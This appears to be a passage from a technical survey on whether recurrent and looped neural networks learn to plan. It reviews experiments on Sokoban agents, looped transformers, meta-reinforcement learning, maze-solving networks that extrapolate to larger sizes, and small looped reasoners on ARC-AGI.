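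In preliminary measurements, a recurrent model with only two layers trained more slowly than a 16-layer transformer. It processed only about a fifth as many training tokens per second because it had to handle them in order. It was somewhat faster at generating text, taking 0.43 milliseconds per token against the transformer's 0.57.

### Looping without memory between moves

Looped Actor, the agent of Rusch and colleagues, has the opposite kind of recurrence. It applies a shared block of two transformer layers to the current board up to 16 times, then discards the result and starts again at the next move. It stops early when another loop hardly changes its action probabilities, or more exactly when

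D_KL(p₍ₗ₋₁₎ ‖ pₗ) < 0.001

where pₗ is the set of action probabilities after loop l and D_KL measures how far two such sets differ.

The researchers compared Looped Actor with the same block applied once, with 16 separate blocks in sequence, and with a DRC(3,3) that carried no state between moves. After 100 million training steps on unfiltered Boxoban levels, Looped Actor did about twice as well as the network with separate blocks, even though it had 0.5 million weights and the other network had 8 million. It also did substantially better than the stateless DRC. The network that applied the block once learned almost nothing. The three transformers ranked in the same order in Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free one car.

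To test whether the additional loops were necessary, the researchers trained versions that always used 4, 8 or 16. The version with 16 matched the adaptive one, while those with 4 and 8 did substantially worse. Yet the adaptive agent rarely needed all 16 loops and ran more than 60% faster than the version that always used them. A few positions probably need much more computation than the rest, and a mistake in one of them can make a level unsolvable.

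Rusch and colleagues then tested how much of the solution the agent had found after each loop. They computed shortest solutions for 50,000 unfiltered and medium levels. They then trained probes to predict which of four boxes a particular future push would move, and in which of four directions.

| Push to predict | Accuracy after 1 loop | Accuracy after 16 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 50% | 75% |
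| Fourth | 30% | 45% |
| Sixteenth | 27% | 30% |

A probe on the input, before any looping, scored 27% for the next push and 16% for the sixteenth. The loops clearly add information about the solution, but mostly about its beginning. The 50% after one loop is only 8 points above the 42% expected from a random choice among pushes that don't run into anything.

These probes predict the pushes in a shortest solution, whereas those on the DRC agents predict the pushes the agent will make. They would therefore miss much of a detailed plan to solve the level another way. There were no interventions, so the results also don't show that the agent uses the information about later pushes. The results are good evidence that looping brings the agent closer to a solution, but weaker evidence that it follows a plan.

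In levels that the agent solved, the average number of loops also rose with the number of pushes remaining, from about six with one push left to more than ten with 19 left. In levels it failed, the two had no meaningful relationship. One would expect this pattern if the agent were working through the remaining pushes. But positions with many pushes left tend to offer more reasonable next moves, and an agent that only compared those moves might also take longer to settle.

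### Weights, steps and state

The versions with 4, 8 and 16 loops best isolate the effect of serial steps, because they have the same weights and carry no state between moves. More steps made the agent better. Anokhin and colleagues' results from arranging four units in different ways support the same conclusion. They also show that steps within a move matter much less once an agent can continue its work at the next move.

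The results are mixed on whether sharing weights across steps helps. Looped Actor did better than a network with 16 separate blocks even when it always ran 16 loops. Both then made the same number of serial steps, so the advantage can't come from extra steps or from stopping early. Among the DRC agents, however, running one layer nine times worked worse than running nine different layers once.

The size of the repeated block may explain part of this disagreement. The block in Looped Actor has more than three times as many weights as a DRC layer, and its attention can connect any two squares, while a DRC layer mainly combines neighbouring ones. Sharing weights may help when one block can do a complete step of the work and hurt when the block is too small. Another difference is that extra layers add carried memory to a DRC but not to Looped Actor's competitor.

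The network with separate blocks was also a weak baseline. If Looped Actor solved twice as many levels, this baseline can have solved at most about half of all levels. The ResNet of Taufeeque and colleagues, which also has separate layers and no carried state, solved 87.8% of unfiltered test levels after the same number of training steps. Rusch and colleagues trained all their transformers with the same settings, which may have suited the shared block better. On 20 robotic manipulation tasks, which they consider less dependent on multistep planning, the two designs had similar average success rates of 69.7% and 68.5%. Sharing weights may therefore mainly help a network learn a planning task faster.

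Carried state is the hardest of the three to isolate because it spreads information across the board, adds serial steps with every move and lets an agent keep a plan it has already made. Anokhin and colleagues measured the combined effect. Looped Actor shows that an agent can do without carried state if it has enough steps within each move. However, Rusch and colleagues did not train an ordinary DRC(3,3) alongside their stateless one, so their experiment doesn't show how much the missing state reduced its performance.

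A network doesn't need any particular kind of recurrence to play Sokoban well. The smallest networks with good evidence of a plan have one recurrent layer and carried state. DRC(1,9) acts on its plan, and DRC(1,1) at least represents one, though mainly for the near future. Harder levels probably require more. On unfiltered levels, agents with carried state gained almost nothing from having more than two to four layers, but on medium levels DRC(9,1) finished ahead of DRC(3,3), although both make the same number of layer passes per move. Anokhin and colleagues trained and tested their agents only on easier levels, so a few layers may have been enough because those levels require little planning.

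## Whether the memory must be laid out like the problem

All the recurrent networks for which there is good evidence of a plan in Sokoban keep their memory as a grid, with one position for each square of the board. Their success may depend on this layout as much as on recurrence. Guez and colleagues write that recurrence "by itself was also not enough". When they replaced the DRC's convolutional layers with ordinary LSTM layers, whose memory is a flat list of numbers, the share of unfiltered levels solved after a billion training steps fell from 99% to 74%.

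The feedforward ResNet, which processes the board as a grid but carries no memory, solved 96% of levels. By the end of training, it did much better than the recurrent network without a grid. Early in training, though, both were far behind the DRC, which has a grid and recurrence.

### Why a grid makes plans easier to extend

The DRC extends a rightward route by passing activation from one square to the next in its path channels. Its convolutions use the same weight for this everywhere on the board, so if training strengthens that weight because of a box in the top row, routes in the bottom row improve too.

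A flat network that stored the same plan with one unit for each square and direction would need 56 separate weights to extend rightward routes, one for each pair of horizontally adjacent squares in the eight-by-eight playing area. It could learn each weight only from levels in which a box moves between those two squares. It would also have to learn that most other pairs of units should not affect each other. On the full ten-by-ten grid, a three-by-three convolution connects one channel to another with nine weights, whereas connecting every position to every other takes 10,000.

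The grid also lines up the memory with the observation, so information about a wall enters at the position where the network stores routes through that square. A negative weight can then suppress those routes directly. A flat network has to learn which inputs belong with which parts of its memory.

The layout therefore builds in two facts about Sokoban: effects are local, and the rules are the same everywhere. It doesn't include the rules, so the network still has to learn what a push does and how to join pushes into a route. This helps much less than a simulator would, but it is still a substantial hint. Locality may matter less than the uniformity of the rules, since the attention in Looped Actor can connect any two squares.

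### What the flat LSTM lacked

The flat LSTM differed from the DRC in size as well as layout. Its encoder also produced 3,200 numbers, but an extra layer compressed them to 200 before they reached the memory. Each of its three LSTM layers had 200 units, so it carried 1,200 numbers from one move to the next, compared with 19,200 in DRC(3,3). Using a separate unit for each combination of square and direction would take 256 units, more than a single layer had. A denser code could fit, but the network would have to learn both the code and how to plan with it.

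The flat network's memory is smaller partly because of its flat design. A flat layer with as much memory as a DRC layer would need about 41 million weights for the connections from the previous output alone, while the DRC needs 36,864. Guez and colleagues list about 2.15 million weights in total for the flat network and 2.04 million for DRC(3,3), though the later replication corrected the DRC figure to about 1.3 million. By either count, the flat network had more weights than the DRC despite its smaller memory.

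The DRC clearly beat the flat LSTM on only two of the five Atari games, where Guez and colleagues fed the encoded image to the flat LSTM without compressing it. Compression may therefore explain part of the flat LSTM's poor result in Sokoban, although the Atari games may also depend less on a spatial memory.

The evidence on thinking time is also limited. The flat network that failed to benefit from extra steps was LSTM(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, not the LSTM(3,3) that solved 74% of levels. A larger flat network might have learned to use the time.

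### Looping without a map of the board

Ghugare and colleagues designed their recurrent block, the interpolation recurrent unit (IRU), partly because earlier designs for model-free planning needed a complete view of the problem from above. The IRU is the minimal block from the first section. On each pass, it averages the old state with a newly computed one, using a forget value as the weight on the old state. For example, if a number in the state is 0.8, the newly computed value is −0.4 and the forget value is 0.75, the number becomes 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5. The block's two linear layers connect every number in the state to every other, so no position in the memory corresponds to a place on the board.

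In the complete network, a shortcut also adds the previous state to the result of each pass. The state starts from zero at every move, so the network loops within a move but carries no state over to the next.

Ghugare and colleagues tested it on three groups of tasks. In Boxpick, an agent on a six-by-six board picks up boxes and puts them on targets. In Lights Out, pressing a switch on a grid also flips its neighbours, and the agent has to reach a given pattern. OGBench consists of simulated navigation and robot manipulation tasks, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data how to reach goals.

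More recurrent steps generally helped. In the harder Boxpick tasks and in robot manipulation, going from one step to ten improved performance up to tenfold, although five steps were often enough for the best results on the discrete puzzles. More steps brought only marginal gains in the OGBench navigation tasks, where the agent has to combine parts of recorded routes, even though one might expect route-finding to benefit from serial computation. Looping evidently doesn't help much with every task that involves a long sequence of actions.

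The table compares a ten-step IRU with a ResNet and a plain feedforward network. The ResNet used about twice as much computation and about five times as many weights as the IRU. Each cell gives the success rate on the training tasks a tenth of the way through training and at the end.

| Task | IRU, ten steps | ResNet | Plain feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxpick, 3 boxes, neighbouring quadrants | 88.6% → 99.7% | 77.1% → 99.7% | 28.6% → 60.5% |
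| Boxpick, 4 boxes, neighbouring quadrants | 88.0% → 99.6% | 45.7% → 98.8% | 12.1% → 34.1% |
| Boxpick, 1 of 4 boxes off target | 94.0% → 95.0% | 91.0% → 90.6% | 48.6% → 73.2% |
| Boxpick, 2 of 4 boxes off target | 95.5% → 98.9% | 69.2% → 82.5% | 21.6% → 64.3% |
| Lights Out, 3×3 | 65.4% → 100% | 44.3% → 84.2% | 0.3% → 0.5% |
| Lights Out, 4×5 | 30.9% → 72.3% | 0.5% → 0.3% | 3.9% → 1.6% |

The IRU usually learned faster, but in the first two Boxpick tasks the ResNet eventually did as well or nearly as well. The largest difference was on the larger Lights Out board, where only the IRU learned to solve many puzzles.

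Lights Out is an unusual test of planning because pressing a switch twice cancels out and a solution is a set of switches that can be pressed in any order. The agent still has to combine information from the whole board to find that set. A plain feedforward network of the size Ghugare and colleagues used could represent a solution for the 3×3 board, so its score of 0.5% must reflect a failure of training. They mostly used standard training settings without tuning them for each design, and better settings might reduce the gap.

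They also tested whether looping helps by producing better training data. In two Boxpick tasks, one agent played while a second agent with its own weights learned only from the first one's data. Performance improved most when the second agent used five steps, even if the first used only one. When the first agent used five steps and the second used one, the second did worse than a one-step agent that learned from its own play. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the looped network can learn from the data, not from better exploration.

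In another experiment, Ghugare and colleagues calculated how much value an agent would lose by using one step instead of five for a few moves before returning to five. The loss peaked in the first half of an episode and fell towards zero as the boxes reached their places. An agent that plans should show this pattern, but early moves may also be harder for an agent that applies rules to the current board. Ghugare and colleagues did not probe the network for future moves or edit its activations.

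When they replaced the IRU with an LSTM of the same depth, performance rose slightly. They kept the IRU because it was twice as fast and had half as many weights. An ordinary LSTM can therefore do well on a multistep puzzle without a grid-shaped memory, at least when it runs several times per move. But Boxpick is a smaller problem than Sokoban. Its board has 36 squares, and the IRU's state has 256 numbers, so there is less to gain from sharing weights across squares. The agent also picks boxes up instead of pushing them, so it can presumably correct most mistakes.

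### Behaviour that looks model-based

The main networks in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) are ordinary LSTMs, without a grid or extra ticks. They learn from reward on a series of related tasks, and their input includes the last action and its reward. After training, the researchers freeze the weights, so a network can adapt to a new task only by changing its hidden state. This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning.

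One experiment used the two-step task, which neuroscientists developed to separate planning from habit. At the start of each trial, the agent chooses action A or B. A leads to state a with a probability of 0.75 and to state b otherwise, while B has the opposite probabilities. One of the two states gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better state varies from episode to episode. If a is better, the expected reward is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

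Trials with an unlikely transition are the most informative. Suppose the agent chooses A, arrives in b and receives a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat A, because A was rewarded. An agent that uses a model of the transitions switches to B, because B usually leads to the state where it found the reward. Researchers therefore measure how often an agent repeats its choice after each combination of transition and outcome. The LSTM showed the model-based pattern, even though a model-free method had trained it.

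*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern when the better state changed during an episode. The network's reward prediction errors also closely matched the predictions of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89) and were unrelated to those of a model-free one.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already described two ways to produce the pattern without planning. The first uses the last trial as a cue for the next action:

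| Last trial | Next action | Result if the last action was A |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in a | A | repeat after a common transition |
| Reward in b | B | switch after a rare transition |
| No reward in a | B | switch after a common transition |
| No reward in b | A | repeat after a rare transition |

An agent that follows these four habits makes choices that show exactly the pattern expected from model-based control, even though it never works out where an action will lead.

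The second strategy estimates a hidden fact about the task, namely which state is currently better. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that a is better, and suppose the better state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. After a reward in a, the new estimate is

p′ = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

so p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after one reward there and to about 0.94 after two, if we ignore the small chance that the better state has changed in between. The agent then follows a fixed habit of choosing A when a is probably better and B otherwise. With the best settings, this "latent-state" agent earned about as much as a model-based one, which was rewarded on 64.9% of trials. A simple model-free agent was rewarded on 59.4%. Training on reward alone therefore gives a network little reason to plan if it can learn this strategy.

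Wang and colleagues examined how choices depended on several earlier trials, and argue that the pattern rules out an alternative model-free mechanism. This kind of analysis rules out the first strategy in Akam and colleagues, which responds only to the last trial. It doesn't rule out the latent-state strategy, because the agent's estimate of the latent state also builds up over many trials. Akam and colleagues could distinguish that strategy from model-based control only by fitting complete models of both to the choices.

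*Learning to reinforcement learn* acknowledges the objection and suggests that its network may work this way. Ji-An and Mattar (2022) tested this directly in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* by training recurrent networks on the task and fitting several models to their choices. Model-based and latent-state models both fitted well overall, but only the latent-state models reproduced the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial. With more training, the networks' activations moved closer to the latent-state solution.

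*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) gives a similar account of simpler tasks. It compares an ordinary recurrent agent with one that loses its memory between episodes but is given the identity of the current task after the first episode. The two agents learned at similar speeds and ended up behaving similarly, which suggests that the ordinary agent used its memory mainly to identify the task.

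The two-step results are good evidence that a flat recurrent network can infer hidden facts and act on them. They are poor evidence of lookahead, because a latent-state agent can choose using information about the present, without representing a future state.

A version of the task in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* makes habits harder to use by occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A starts to lead mostly to b. After a reversal, a fixed link from the better state to an action stops working. But two transition patterns and two possible better states make only four combinations, and a heavily trained network could learn a response to each. If a signal announces the reversals, as in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, the network doesn't have to infer which transition pattern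 applies. A task with far more combinations, such as Sokoban, would be a stronger test.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* also cites work by Ilin and colleagues as an example of more explicit planning. In 2007, they trained recurrent networks on random mazes and found that the networks could approximate dynamic programming. Those networks were "cellular", with a copy of the same small network for each square of the maze, so their layout matched the problem too.

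### Recurrence with imagined rollouts

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes an agent that has a flat memory and clearly evaluates possible routes. It has 100 gated recurrent units, which are similar to LSTM units but simpler. The agent moves through a four-by-four maze whose opposite edges connect. It can see the walls, but it first has to find a hidden goal. Each time it reaches the goal, it starts again from a random square and has to return to it.

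Before any move, the agent can simulate a route of up to eight steps, called a rollout. It picks each simulated action from its own policy, and a learned world model predicts the next position and whether the route has reached the goal. The agent then receives the simulated actions and the result as an extra input. Each episode lasts 20 seconds. A real move takes 400 milliseconds and a rollout takes 120, so a rollout is worthwhile only if it saves more than 0.3 moves on average.

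After training, the agent used rollouts in about 30% of its steps. It used more of them far from the goal and at the start of a trial, when it needed a new route. The 94 people who did the same task also thought longer in these situations. Jensen and colleagues estimated thinking time by accounting for the time each person needed to see the position and respond, which they measured in episodes that displayed the best path.

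The agent's probability of starting a rollout correlated with human thinking time at 0.186. Distance to the goal alone had a higher correlation, 0.272, and controlling for distance reduced the agent's correlation to 0.070. The rollout probability therefore accounts for some differences in thinking time that distance doesn't, but much of the agreement arises because people and agents both think more when the goal is far away.

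When the researchers made the agent perform more rollouts after it had found the goal, it needed fewer moves to return to it, with gains up to at least 15 rollouts. An imagined route that reached the goal made the agent more likely to take its first action, while one that failed made it less likely. This comes close to search as defined here, because the agent generates candidate routes and responds to their predicted outcomes.

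But the agent's designers supplied a separate objective for learning the world model, a procedure for generating rollouts and a channel for returning the results. Through training on reward, the agent learned when to use this procedure and how to respond to the results. In this respect it resembles Thinker more than the DRC. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* describes a similar arrangement, in which a recurrent network is penalised for requesting information from a separate module.

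Jensen and colleagues also ran the network for the same number of extra steps with the rollout feedback set to zero, and its choices improved much less. The extra recurrent computation evidently contributed little by itself in this agent. However, the agent had always received rollout feedback during training, so training did little to teach it to use steps without feedback. An agent trained without rollouts might have learned to use them, as the DRC did.

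As their policies improved during training, networks of every size tested used fewer rollouts and relied more on immediate responses. Smaller networks often used more rollouts than larger ones. A flat recurrent network can apparently learn to make many of these decisions directly, although there is much less to work out in a 16-square maze than in a Sokoban level.

### Comparisons still to make

None of these experiments changes only the layout of the memory. Guez and colleagues also changed its size and the input, and Ghugare and colleagues did not include a recurrent network with a grid memory in their Boxpick and Lights Out comparisons. A better comparison would train flat and grid networks on Boxoban and Boxpick with the same number of recurrent steps, and give the flat network a larger memory and an uncompressed observation. Testing an IRU that carries its state between moves would also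 show whether a flat network can continue a plan. Solve rates alone would not answer that question, so the comparison should include probes and interventions.

In robot manipulation, important variables such as joint angles and grips don't form a natural map. If planning needs a memory laid out like the problem, designers would have to find a suitable layout for each such task. The IRU's gains on manipulation tasks suggest that looping can help without such a layout, but they don't show that the network plans.

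To separate the effects of layout and size in Sokoban, an experimenter could shuffle the squares of every board in the same way before the image reaches the network, so that neighbouring squares end up far apart. The observation would contain the same information, and the DRC would have the same memory and the same number of weights and ticks, but its connections would no longer match the board. If a DRC trained on shuffled boards learned as slowly as the flat LSTM, the layout would explain most of its advantage. If it still learned quickly and formed plans, its larger memory would be a more likely explanation.

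## Whether looped networks can solve longer problems than they were trained on

A network that has learned a step-by-step procedure should be able to solve longer problems by making more passes. In the maze from the section on serial steps, each pass spread correct distances by one more square, so a network that had learned this update on 12-move paths could solve a 100-move path in 100 passes. A heuristic such as "turn towards the goal at every junction" may solve many small mazes because they have few junctions, but it will solve fewer as the mazes grow, and running the network for longer won't help. Researchers therefore train networks on short problems and test them on longer ones, with more passes than in training. High scores at the training length aren't enough, because Ghugare and colleagues proved that a policy with too little computing time can sometimes match the best policy on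 every training task and still fail on longer ones.

Test results can understate or overstate what a network has learned. A network may have learned a sound procedure and still fail on larger problems, because its output layer accepts only one board size or because small errors build up over many passes. The scoring method can also lower its results on larger problems. If a network marks each square of a path correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it will mark a ten-square path perfectly in 99% of cases but a 500-square path in only 61%, with the same procedure. Conversely, a network may pass the test with a procedure that involves no planning, or with one that works only because the larger problems resemble the training problems in everything but size.

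### More boxes and larger boards in Sokoban

When Guez and colleagues raised the number of boxes from four to seven, DRC(3,3) lost little performance, while DRC(1,1) lost considerably more. DRC(3,3) evidently didn't depend on patterns specific to four boxes. The result is weaker evidence about longer plans, because each box still moves within an eight-by-eight area. Each extra box mainly adds another route to store, which may be why DRC(1,1), with a third as many memory channels, lost more.

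Larger boards are a better test of length, but the DRC's output layer accepts only ten-by-ten boards. Its convolutional layers have no such limit, so Taufeeque and colleagues kept the trained recurrent layers and replaced the output layer. They used probes that predict the agent's next move at every square, and combined the predictions for each possible move a into one score:

score(a) = 1.21 · mean − 0.06 · maximum + 0.21 · share of positive squares + bₐ

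They fitted the three weights and the four constants bₐ on 3,000 ordinary levels so that the new layer would choose the same moves as the old one. A layer this simple can hardly do any planning, so success on larger boards must come from the recurrent layers. The new layer's accuracy was only 77.9% on medium levels, so some failures may be due to it rather than to the plan.

The researchers tested the modified network on a public collection of 1,173 levels, with a limit of 1,000 steps.

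| Size of level | Levels | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than the training boards | 486 | 221 (45%) |
| Larger in one dimension | 203 | 38 (19%) |
| Larger in both dimensions | 484 | 64 (13%) |

The decline is steep, but the larger levels in this collection also tend to be harder. Comparing levels within one set separates size from difficulty better. In Simple Sokoban, the network solved 47.1% of the levels larger than ten by ten and 55.7% of all levels. In Sokoban Jr. 2, it solved 45.0% of the larger levels and 48.1% of all levels. It solved none of the 50 levels in the set called Sokoban, and Taufeeque and colleagues themselves had difficulty with the sets where it solved nothing. The largest levels it solved were three to four times the size of the training levels, in both area and number of boxes. The recurrent layers therefore learned something that carries over to larger boards.

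Taufeeque and colleagues found a limit in a more controlled test. They built square levels in which the agent has to push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a zig-zag of vertical lanes. These levels are straightforward but long. The network solved them up to 15 by 15, with five lanes. From 16 by 16, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but failed to solve the levels, however many thinking steps it had.

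If the network extended a route by one square per pass, it would eventually reach the target, so its procedure must be somewhat different. Activation may fade as it spreads along a route. Zig-zags also have many corners, and the kernels that carry a route around a corner are weaker than those for straight lines.

Extra time had mixed effects on ordinary levels. In most sets of the collection, two to four thinking steps helped and further steps didn't, though one level needed 128. The agent solved another level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more. With six thinking steps, the agent solved an additional 6.9% of medium Boxoban levels but failed 2.2% that it had solved without them.

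Looped Actor provides no comparable evidence, because Rusch and colleagues trained and tested it on Boxoban boards of one size, with at most 16 loops.

### From small mazes to large ones

Problem length is easier to vary in mazes. Most of the maze networks learn by supervised training. They receive a picture of a maze and mark the path, and training compares their answer with the correct one, which contains the whole path but not the steps for finding it. These networks don't learn from reward, so they can't show what model-free training would produce, but they show whether a loop can learn a reusable procedure.

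In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained convolutional networks on 50,000 nine-by-nine mazes and tested them on 10,000 thirteen-by-thirteen ones. The recurrent networks repeated one block of four layers, and the feedforward networks differed only in using separate weights for each block. An answer counted as correct only if the whole marked path was right.

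| Number of layers | Large mazes solved, recurrent | Large mazes solved, feedforward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| 28 | 20.0% | 14.7% |
| 36 | 23.0% | 17.7% |
| 44 | 29.7% | 22.5% |

Sharing weights helped only modestly at equal depth, while running additional passes helped much more. Deeper recurrent networks trained with 20 passes solved about half of the large mazes when run for 20 passes and more than 70% when run for 25.

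Additional passes also let each square receive information from further away, which alone might explain the improvement. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues widened the area that each convolution covers in both kinds of network. Accuracy rose slightly, and the recurrent networks' lead grew.

A similar check used a second task, in which the network reads a string of bits and outputs, for each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd. The best feedforward networks could draw on as much of the string as recurrent networks with 16 passes, yet they did far worse on strings longer than those in training. With enough passes, the recurrent networks solved more than 90% of the longer strings. In one example, a network's outputs settled roughly in order from first to last, as they would in a simple hand-written program. The task involves no choices, so these results show that a network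 can learn a procedure that extends to longer problems without learning to plan.

### Overthinking

Schwarzschild and colleagues took each recurrent network's answer from the pass at which the network was most confident. This partly hid a problem that Bansal, Emam and colleagues call overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022). When such networks ran for much longer than in training, their accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

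The networks received the maze only at the start, so they couldn't recover any detail that they lost or distorted along the way. They had also always trained with the same number of passes, which allowed them to learn behaviour that was useful only at a particular pass. Bansal and colleagues made one change for each of these weaknesses. The first, called recall, supplies the problem x again at every pass:

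φₜ₊₁ = r([φₜ, x])

where φₜ is the state after t passes and r is the repeated block. The DRC also has this feature.

The second change is a training method called progressive loss. Training runs the network for a random number of passes, treats the resulting state as a new starting point, and then asks for the solution after a random number of further passes. It adjusts the weights using only those further passes. The total loss is

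L = (1 − α) · L_full + α · L_progressive

where L_full is the error after an ordinary run of 30 passes and α sets the balance between the two. Because the starting point varies, the network can't rely on knowing how many passes it has made. It has to learn an update that improves whatever partial solution it already has.

After training on nine-by-nine mazes, networks with both changes solved 97% of 59-by-59 mazes. Those with recall alone solved 83%, and those without recall failed. On 100 mazes of 201 by 201, the success rate was 74%. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven, so the 74% greatly understates how well the procedure worked at that size. Bansal and colleagues also show a solved 801-by-801 maze, which took 20,000 passes, or about 100,000 layers.

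They then disturbed the networks partway through solving a maze. When they erased a network's state after 50 passes, it solved the maze again from scratch. When they replaced the state with one from a different maze, the network went back to solving the maze in its input. When they moved the goal two steps closer to the start, it corrected its path within a few passes. A fixed sequence of operations that worked only from the original starting state would not have recovered.

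A network that solves larger mazes than it was trained on can still fail on even larger ones. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained maze networks with a different loss, which penalised long running times. These networks solved 93.8% of 33-by-33 mazes but none of the 59-by-59 ones.

### Mazes that differ in more than size

The mazes in these experiments also contained no loops, so only one path led from the start to the goal, and the start was always at a dead end. As *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* points out, the network therefore never had to find the shortest of several paths.

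Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested a network from Bansal and colleagues on mazes without these features. They first confirmed the result for size. With 3,000 passes, the network solved every maze in their tests, which included 100 of each size up to 99 by 99. But when the start could have more than one open neighbour, accuracy fell from 100% to 72% even on nine-by-nine mazes, the size used in training. Loops in the maze also reduced accuracy sharply, and running more than 30 passes made no difference.

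The failures on mazes with loops help identify the procedure. The two mazes below, where S is the start and G is the goal, are identical except that the right-hand one has an extra opening in the top row.

```
#########      #########
#S  #   #      #S      #
### # # #      ### # # #
#     #G#      #     #G#
#########      #########
```

Dead-end filling repeatedly erases any open square that has only one open neighbour, except for the start and the goal. In the left-hand maze, it erases the two squares at the far left of the bottom row, and the remaining squares form the 12-move path to the goal. In the right-hand maze, it erases the same two squares and then stops because there are no more dead ends. The shortest path in this maze takes eight moves along the top, but the method also leaves the detour through the bottom row.

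The network makes the same mistake. Knutson and colleagues compared it with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes, with and without loops, and the two gave identical answers 98.8% of the time, including wrong ones. They can give different answers for other starting positions. If the start in the left-hand maze were at the junction in the bottom row, dead-end filling would erase both blind branches and leave the correct path, but the network often fails on mazes of this kind.

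The network has therefore learned a procedure that works at almost any size but solves a narrower problem than finding the shortest path. Testing on larger problems can show whether a network has learned a general procedure or heuristics that depend on size. Distinguishing planning from a simpler procedure that gives the same answers also requires test problems on which the simpler procedure would fail.

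One possible remedy is to include loops in the training mazes. When Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on nine-by-nine mazes in which each wall had a 1% chance of becoming an opening, overall accuracy rose sharply. But as they added more loops, the networks became worse at solving mazes larger than those they were trained on, and the researchers could no longer identify a procedure the networks followed. Perhaps the original network did so well on larger mazes because its training mazes could be solved by such a simple method.

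Knutson and colleagues found that, on most mazes, Bansal and colleagues' network ended up alternating between two states while the path it marked stayed correct. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that their networks succeeded by converging to a fixed point, a state that further passes leave unchanged. PI-Net, a network designed to reach a fixed point, did so on every maze Knutson and colleagues checked, but it made more mistakes on mazes larger than 59 by 59. A network can therefore settle on a wrong answer or give a correct one without settling. A rule that stops the network only when its internal state stops changing might never stop it. Looped Actor's rule avoids this problem because it compares action probabilities instead of internal states.

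### How much depends on the training run

In *DART*, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) again trained networks with recall on nine-by-nine mazes and found that the networks didn't always generalize to larger ones. Their training method, also called DART, adds noise to the correct answers and trains a second network, a critic, to distinguish these softened answers from the first network's output. The first network learns to produce answers that the critic can't tell apart from correct ones. The paper also tests label smoothing, a simpler method in which the training target gives a little probability to wrong answers. The table shows accuracy at the end of long runs and how much it varied between training runs.

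| Training method | 13×13 mazes | 31×31 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 73.9% ± 26.0 |
| Progressive loss | 99.1% | 75.0% ± 16.7 |
| Label smoothing | not reported | 98.2% ± 0.6 |
| DART | 100% | 99.9% ± 0.1 |

With ordinary training, one network solved nearly all the large mazes and another only about 48%, although the results on 13-by-13 mazes were almost perfect. The average appears to rest on these two runs, so it's a poor estimate of how often training succeeds. Still, networks with the same design and training can evidently learn procedures that differ greatly in how well they work on larger mazes. Progressive loss also did much worse here than in Bansal and colleagues' experiments on even larger mazes, so its success must depend on other details of training. Label smoothing achieved most of DART's improvement without a critic.

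On chess puzzles, recall alone didn't prevent overthinking. Tran and colleagues trained networks on the 500,000 easiest puzzles in a set and tested them on harder ones. Ordinary networks solved 80.8% after about 30 passes but only 0.9% after 50. In a sample of 512 puzzles, they found the correct move at some point in 84.8% but had lost it in every one of those by the end. Progressive loss largely prevented this, keeping accuracy at about 83.5% after 50 passes. DART peaked higher, at 84.8%, but fell to 11.1% after 50 passes unless combined with progressive loss.

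Even the stable networks gained almost nothing after about 40 passes. The puzzles also ask only for the first move, and their difficulty ratings reflect how well people do on them. The results therefore don't show how many moves ahead the networks look.

### Small looped reasoners

In 2025, two small looped networks did surprisingly well on puzzles on which much larger language models did poorly. One of them, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), has 27 million weights. According to IBM's *What is a hierarchical reasoning model (HRM)?*, it combines a fast module for detailed computation with a slower one that guides it. An outer loop repeats the whole process to refine the answer.

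The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has only about 7 million weights and uses one small block for both jobs. It keeps a draft answer y and a working state z, and repeats

```
z ← f(z, y, x)      several times
y ← f(z, y)         once
```

where x is the puzzle. The working state therefore changes several times before each revision of the answer.

Both networks attracted attention for their scores on the ARC-AGI benchmark. Each task gives a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM scored 32% on the first version and 2% on the harder second version. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists TRM at about 45% and 8%.

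ARC Prize removed or replaced parts of HRM to find out where the model's score came from. Its August 2025 analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports that the two-speed hierarchy made little difference compared with an ordinary transformer of similar size. The outer loop contributed substantially, especially during training. Looping therefore helped partly as a training method, since a network trained to correct its own drafts may learn more even if it makes few corrections when tested.

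HRM also needed many altered copies of each training puzzle, though 300 were enough and the original work used 1,000. ARC Prize concluded that most of HRM's performance came from memorising solutions to the tasks in the evaluation.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) suggests that similar factors affect TRM's performance. Taking a majority vote over 1,000 samples raised its score by 10.75 percentage points over a single answer. TRM also receives a label that identifies the puzzle, and without the correct label its accuracy fell to zero. A general procedure for working out rules from examples shouldn't need such a label. These results leave a real but smaller role for looping. They don't show whether more loops solve longer problems, because ARC-AGI doesn't vary solution length.

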